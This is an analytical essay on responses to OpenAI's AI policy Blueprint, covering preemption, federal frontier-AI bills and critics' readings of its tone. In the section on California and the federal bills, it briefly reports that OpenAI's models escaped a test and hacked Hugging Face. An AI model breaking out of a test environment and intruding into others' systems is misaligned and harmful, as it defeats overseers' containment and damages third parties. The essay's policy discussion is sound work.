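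In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz nevertheless called the new blueprint "a highly reasonable document, well exceeding expectations". He liked its attention to recursive self-improvement and strongly agreed with giving responsibility to CAISI instead of the National Security Agency. He thought an evaluation with a deadline was hard to argue against because it would barely slow companies down. He expected that if the results were alarming enough, the government would step in with or without specific authority, and the major companies would cooperate. He had been more critical in January 2025, when he objected that the tests were not meant to decide whether a model should be released.

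He had never rejected preemption outright. Even in the critique he saw the appeal of a common standard, and his objection was to trading state laws for a voluntary scheme. Now that OpenAI was offering compulsory rules, he called the exchange a possible "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about extinction. But he had five concerns:

1. The penalties might be too small. Fines of a million dollars would not be enough, and even a billion probably wouldn't be on its own, so the government must be able to force companies to comply.
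2. The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
3. Congress might weaken rules that were already weak. The state laws were political compromises, and OpenAI's opening offer might turn out to be the best one.
4. Preemption might cover too much. If Congress barred states from the whole subject of frontier risk and then never acted again, that would be a very high price for some transparency.
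5. People might conclude that the problem of frontier risk had been solved.

The fourth concern is the most serious because it would be the hardest to fix. Congress can raise a fine that is too low, but that may take years, and the states could not make up for the low fine in the meantime.

Mowshowitz also made his approval conditional on OpenAI and the political action committees it supports sticking to the new position. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that sought to preempt state AI laws. His donations don't commit the company, but they are the kind of political activity Mowshowitz had in mind.

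### California and the federal bills

OpenAI called its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states would pass similar laws, which Congress would then turn into a national standard. In July, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He said they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI had made a similar argument in January 2025.

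After OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Lehane wrote in September that if a model breaks through an organization's security during development or testing and gets into its protected systems, the developer should have to notify that organization promptly. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organizations that could assess AI risks. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, but he said a recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider.

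In the same post, Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before it adjourned. One of several proposals, a June House draft called the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it with the FRONTIER Act. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI welcomed that bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions".

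On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, although it had proposed one itself in June. A day earlier, Gold and Wu (2026) had described OpenAI in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* as "most supportive" of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

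By 4 December the leading bills had moved past what OpenAI had proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow

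All three bills would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint conflicts with them on both points. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing system Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", but its endorsement of the FRONTIER Act's audits came before Trahan revised the bill.

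## Does the Blueprint's tone show OpenAI's intentions, and what did other readers think?

The Blueprint's tone shows that OpenAI was courting the incoming Trump administration and was willing to say nothing about extinction or loss of control while doing so. Mowshowitz went further, concluding that OpenAI wanted people to notice its cynicism. He had little evidence for this, and most other readers saw the Blueprint as ordinary lobbying.

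### The argument from tone

Mowshowitz spread his argument over several angry paragraphs, but it comes down to this:

1. The Blueprint reads as openly cynical. Its authors promote the company's interests in a mix of political and corporate language, and barely hide it.
2. Skilled authors could have hidden it better.
3. So they wanted readers to notice.
4. People who want others to see them as cynical are showing who they are, and readers should believe them.

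He only implied the second step, by asking OpenAI to "play with at least some style and grace". For the first, he relied heavily on his own reaction, writing that he reads documents all day and they very rarely make him feel ill. He added that if the text doesn't cause a reader pain, on some level he shouldn't trust that reader. This makes the first step hard to test, because he discounts the opinion of anyone who read the Blueprint calmly.

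Mowshowitz called the offending phrases "fnords". The word comes from *Principia Discordia*, a 1965 parody of religious texts, and became famous through *The Illuminatus! Trilogy*, satirical novels by Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson. In the novels, schools train children not to see the word consciously. Newspapers are full of it, so adults feel uneasy when they read the news and can't think clearly about it. To "see the fnords" is to notice the manipulation. Mowshowitz used the term for phrases that work on a reader's feelings without conveying anything, and he contrasted them with the "words with meanings" in OpenAI's lists of proposals.

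A reader on LessWrong, a rationalist forum that carries Mowshowitz's posts, asked him for an example. The reader found the opening pages "a bit grandstanding" but assumed that people are supposed to talk to politicians that way. Mowshowitz did not answer on the forum.

One good example of the Blueprint's tone is the sentence "We believe in America because America believes in innovation", which OpenAI printed on both page 4 and page 5. A policymaker can't learn from it what the company wants, and nobody in Washington could object to it. OpenAI also called rules or standards "common-sense" six times, usually without saying what they would require. American politicians use such phrases every day, so the phrases are evidence that OpenAI was being vague and flattering, not that it wanted to look corrupt.

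### Why would a company display bad motives?

Mowshowitz had given a possible answer in *Motive Ambiguity* (2020). Suppose a politician wants to prove his loyalty and can support either a useful policy or a wasteful one. If he supports the useful policy, his allies can't tell whether he is loyal or just wants people to benefit. Loyalty is the only likely reason to support the wasteful one, so he chooses it because it is wasteful.

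OpenAI might have had a similar problem. David Robusto of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its *Star-Spangled AI* that OpenAI had for years presented itself as a nonprofit lab that put safety and security first, and was now dropping that image. A new government might have doubted the change. By offending people who worry about AI safety, OpenAI could show that it no longer needed their approval.

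In March 2025 Mowshowitz began calling OpenAI's behavior "vice signaling", a term he hadn't used in the critique. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò had defined it in *Vice Signaling* (2022) as showing off one's bad character by deliberately failing to meet the standards of an audience, or of one section of it. Offending only one section fits this case better than Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI wanted "everyone" to see its cynicism, because a company may offend one group to please another.

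Even so, the theory doesn't fit the Blueprint well. The politician in *Motive Ambiguity* proves himself by choosing the worse policy, but Mowshowitz agreed with most of what OpenAI asked for. A reviewer of *Motive Ambiguity* also argued that people should presume such cases are rare, because incompetence, differing values and ordinary tradeoffs usually explain a harmful choice just as well.

Walmsley and O'Madagain found in an experiment that people tend to assume that someone's worst motive for an action is the main one, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't prove that Mowshowitz made the same mistake, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI thought the language would appeal to Republicans and didn't much care how it sounded to its critics.

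### The race and the red flag

Mowshowitz's first example was the social media post by OpenAI's chief information security officer. The officer wrote that the winner of the AI race would decide whether the future was "free and democratic, or repressed and authoritarian", and that "OpenAI, and the Western World, must win". Mowshowitz replied that if movie villains talked like this, people would find it "too on the nose".

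The post suggests that the race language wasn't just something lobbyists said to politicians, since a security executive was using it in public. But it may also have been sincere. Someone who believes that democracy depends on winning the race may be wrong or reckless without being cynical.

His other main example was OpenAI's story about cars, which appears in both OpenAI's announcement and the Blueprint. According to OpenAI, Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone with a flag to walk ahead of "any car" and limited cars to 4 miles per hour. OpenAI says regulation stunted the British car industry, while American officials helped theirs grow.

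The history is only partly right. Parliament passed the act about 20 years before the first practical gasoline cars, to regulate steam-powered road locomotives. These were mostly farm engines and could weigh up to 14 tons. A crew member had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and the speed limit was 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag but still required someone to walk at least 20 yards ahead, and some counties kept the flag under local rules.

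When cars reached Britain, national law no longer required a flag, but the speed limits and the rule that someone walk ahead of the vehicle did hold the industry back. In 1896 Parliament freed vehicles under three tons from these rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour. OpenAI therefore had a real example of an old safety law obstructing a new technology. The law had been reasonable for huge steam engines on roads full of horses, but it did damage because it was applied to light cars for too long.

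America's record differed less from Britain's than OpenAI implied. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 that required someone to walk an eighth of a mile ahead of steam-powered vehicles, and repealed it two years later. Henry Ford introduced his cheap Model T in 1908, 12 years after Britain freed light cars from its restrictions, so those restrictions can explain only part of America's lead.

OpenAI also claimed that the federal government had helped the car industry by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". The federal government did pay for national highways, but the states still license drivers and set speed limits, so the comparison is weakest on preemption, the point OpenAI most needed it to support.

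Mowshowitz called the Blueprint's story about early cars "highly disingenuous" and took it to mean that regulating OpenAI would be like making someone walk in front of every car with a flag. This exaggerates OpenAI's position, because right after the story OpenAI wrote that AI developers and users should follow clear standards, just as drivers do.

Two news outlets muddled the location of OpenAI's Red Flag Act story. heise online's *Make a wish* objected that only the UK had the act, but OpenAI had named the UK. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Feed Its Data Into AI Systems* summarized it as a story about heavy regulation in Europe.

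### Writing for politicians

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post told him to judge the proposals and largely ignore how the language made him feel. The commenter argued that the campaign for a pause in AI development had failed with politicians and the public, which showed that the AI safety community didn't understand how to talk to them. The commenter added that language this community liked would be "very ineffective at reaching the intended audience".

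The commenter was right about the audience. GZERO Media reported that, besides the event in Washington, OpenAI planned to push for infrastructure investment in Alabama, Pennsylvania, North Carolina and New York. But OpenAI didn't have to avoid discussing safety to win over conservatives. Robusto pointed out that many conservative members of Congress had accepted that basic guardrails for AI were good for business.

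In March, Mowshowitz effectively replied that he could see why OpenAI might think the language would appeal to the government and investors, and why people might consider it spiteful to penalize the company for a strategy that worked. He still thought people should penalize it: "When people tell you who they are, you should believe them."

By then he was writing about OpenAI's March submission to the White House. The two best-known defenses of OpenAI's language also concern that submission, not the Blueprint.

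The writer John Pressman noted that the Trump administration had asked how America could stay ahead in AI, and argued that it more or less demanded language like the Blueprint's from anyone who wanted something. He disliked the framing but agreed with much of the content, including tighter export controls on China and more data centers. He gave the document about three out of five, having expected zero or one. He didn't defend the omissions, and complained that Lehane seemed happy to let the danger of rogue superintelligence drop out of the discussion.

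Mowshowitz considered this the best defense of OpenAI. He answered that companies shouldn't send such signals even when a government wants them, and that OpenAI had gone much too far even if some signaling was unavoidable. The second answer is more convincing because other companies had responded to the same request, and Google's submission suggests OpenAI could have written something milder. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, but Mowshowitz thought its submission read like normal corporate lobbying.

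Pressman's defense is weaker for the Blueprint, because OpenAI was not answering a government request in January and so had more freedom to choose its tone.

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, offered the second defense. The journalist Shakeel Hashim had asked how the submission fit with OpenAI's recent statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Roon answered that the submission did mention CBRN risk, and that OpenAI had to find out what the White House would be "receptive to". Hashim replied that Google and Anthropic had made much more significant suggestions, and that OpenAI's policy team, Lehane in particular, seemed to have very different aims from Roon's. Roon wrote back, "yeah that's possible". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought even this was too charitable. He thought people who choose public relations work tend to seek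 influence without trying to hold consistent beliefs.

This exchange weakens the last step of Mowshowitz's argument, because "who they are" could mean Lehane's team, Altman or the whole company. The Blueprint shows what the policy team was willing to write and what OpenAI's leaders were willing to publish, but it is much weaker evidence of what the researchers wanted.

A company's political activity is better evidence of its intentions than its prose. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called a later OpenAI policy paper "a real improvement" on earlier documents that were "even more floaty and high-level", and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

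### The White House AI Action Plan

Six months after the critique, Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite verdict on another document full of language about an AI race, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he wrote that he had done his "absolute best to ignore all the potshots" in the plan and had concentrated on its proposals.

The plan had many of the faults Mowshowitz had condemned in the Blueprint. It opened with a race for "global dominance" and didn't mention existential risk or loss of control. He complained that its rhetoric "inflicts pain upon the reader throughout". But he concluded that "what matters most is the substance", and was very happy with the plan overall. In January he had said he would remember the Blueprint's rhetoric and broader goals most.

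He had some good reasons for treating the two documents differently. The White House proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and screening requirements for federally funded biology labs. He found many of these proposals too weak, but they would all help. He did worry that the administration would use federal funding to punish states for their AI laws, though the plan promised to respect "prudent laws". OpenAI had proposed less on safety and asked more plainly for relief from state rules.

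One could also argue that motives matter more in a lobbying paper than in a government plan. A government plan tells agencies what to do, so its effects depend mostly on its proposals. When a company asks the public to trust it with voluntary safety measures, people need to know whether it is trustworthy. Mowshowitz did not make this argument in his review, but it would justify paying more attention to OpenAI's tone.

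His explanations for the rhetoric are harder to reconcile. He believed the White House plan was meant to prepare for artificial general intelligence without saying so. He was also willing to accept an optimistic tone from officials who acted responsibly, "even if to do that you have to talk a different talk". OpenAI's defenders had asked for similar understanding in March, and he had refused.

Mowshowitz's verdicts therefore seem to differ mainly because the proposals differ. He might well have forgiven the same language if OpenAI had used it to ask for mandatory safety tests.

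### Other readers of the Blueprint

Other commentators noticed the sales pitch but did not conclude that OpenAI wanted to look bad. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's "AI in America" blueprint is really a list of demands* reduced the Blueprint to 15 things the company wanted from the government. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI advocates for more funding and 'AI economic zones' to drive innovation* (2025), the analyst Holger Mueller called it "a lobbying effort and nothing more than that", though he thought some parts deserved attention. Chris McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, admired the lobbying in *OpenAI's Economic Blueprint Needs a Promise to Match Its Ask* (2025).

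| Reader | View of the rhetoric | What the reader liked | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mowshowitz | Cynical on purpose | Most of the individual requests | Exemption from state safety rules in return for voluntary cooperation |
| Robusto | An attempt to woo the new administration | Action on child abuse material, faster permits, security cooperation | OpenAI concedes very little in return for preemption |
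| McKay | A "masterclass in corporate policy influence" | The urgency and many of the recommendations | No binding commitments from AI companies |
| Gizmodo | Vague and grotesque | Nothing in particular | Government secrets and data would go to private companies |
| heise online | Doubtful about the car history | Rules against child abuse material | The state would pay OpenAI for software instead of paying staff |
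| Sherwood News | A wish list framed as a plan for American superiority | Nothing in particular | A regulatory loophole and billions in public money |
| Mueller | Lobbying | The company's long-term view | Some wishful thinking |

These readers sometimes disagreed about the same passage. Gizmodo warned that OpenAI's request for the government to share security information would feed state secrets into the company's "vast and hungry machines". Mowshowitz responded to the request with "Okay. Yes. Please do." and Robusto considered the security proposals among the least controversial in the Blueprint.

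Gizmodo's reading is the least accurate of the three. OpenAI asked for briefings, test results and advice, not for secrets to train its models on. It requested machine-readable government data in a separate proposal, which it justified by pointing out that much of this data is in the public domain.

Sherwood News made a similar mistake about regulation. It reported that companies could avoid AI rules entirely by working with the government on national security, but the exemption would have covered only state rules on certain risks.

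Robusto and Mowshowitz disagreed about users' responsibility. The Blueprint's clause on this begins "In exchange for having so much freedom", words that Mowshowitz said should send a chill down the reader's spine. It then makes users responsible for the effects of their AI use and says rules must apply to "those using the technology as well as those building it". Robusto took this to mean that users should bear "primary liability" for harm. Mowshowitz approved of the words "as well as", provided companies didn't push all the responsibility onto their customers.

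Mowshowitz read the clause more accurately than Robusto, since OpenAI didn't rank users' liability above its own. But Robusto's reading has some support on the previous page, where OpenAI wrote that the industry builds and deploys AI, "but developers and users are the ones behind the wheel". After a crash, people usually blame the driver before the carmaker. OpenAI never explained how it would divide the blame if a model caused harm through a defect the user couldn't have known about.

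Mowshowitz and Robusto also disagreed about child safety. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was asking for too much, while Robusto wanted it to go further and support laws against sexual images of adults made without their consent.

McKay saw the same self-interest as Mowshowitz but didn't blame OpenAI for it, because he considered corporate lobbying a necessary part of American policymaking. He thought OpenAI had cleverly presented its corporate interests as national ones, so that supporting its growth would seem the same as supporting American leadership. He suggested that even the free computing power for universities would train future workers on OpenAI's tools.

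In return, McKay wanted an enforceable "Promise to America", in which AI companies would guarantee access for public institutions, set specific job targets, share revenue from publicly supported infrastructure, and accept binding commitments on safety and transparency. Mowshowitz would probably have had little interest in the job targets, since he mocked OpenAI for boasting about jobs in data center construction. But McKay, who admired the Blueprint, and Mowshowitz, its angriest critic, wanted much the same thing on binding safety commitments.
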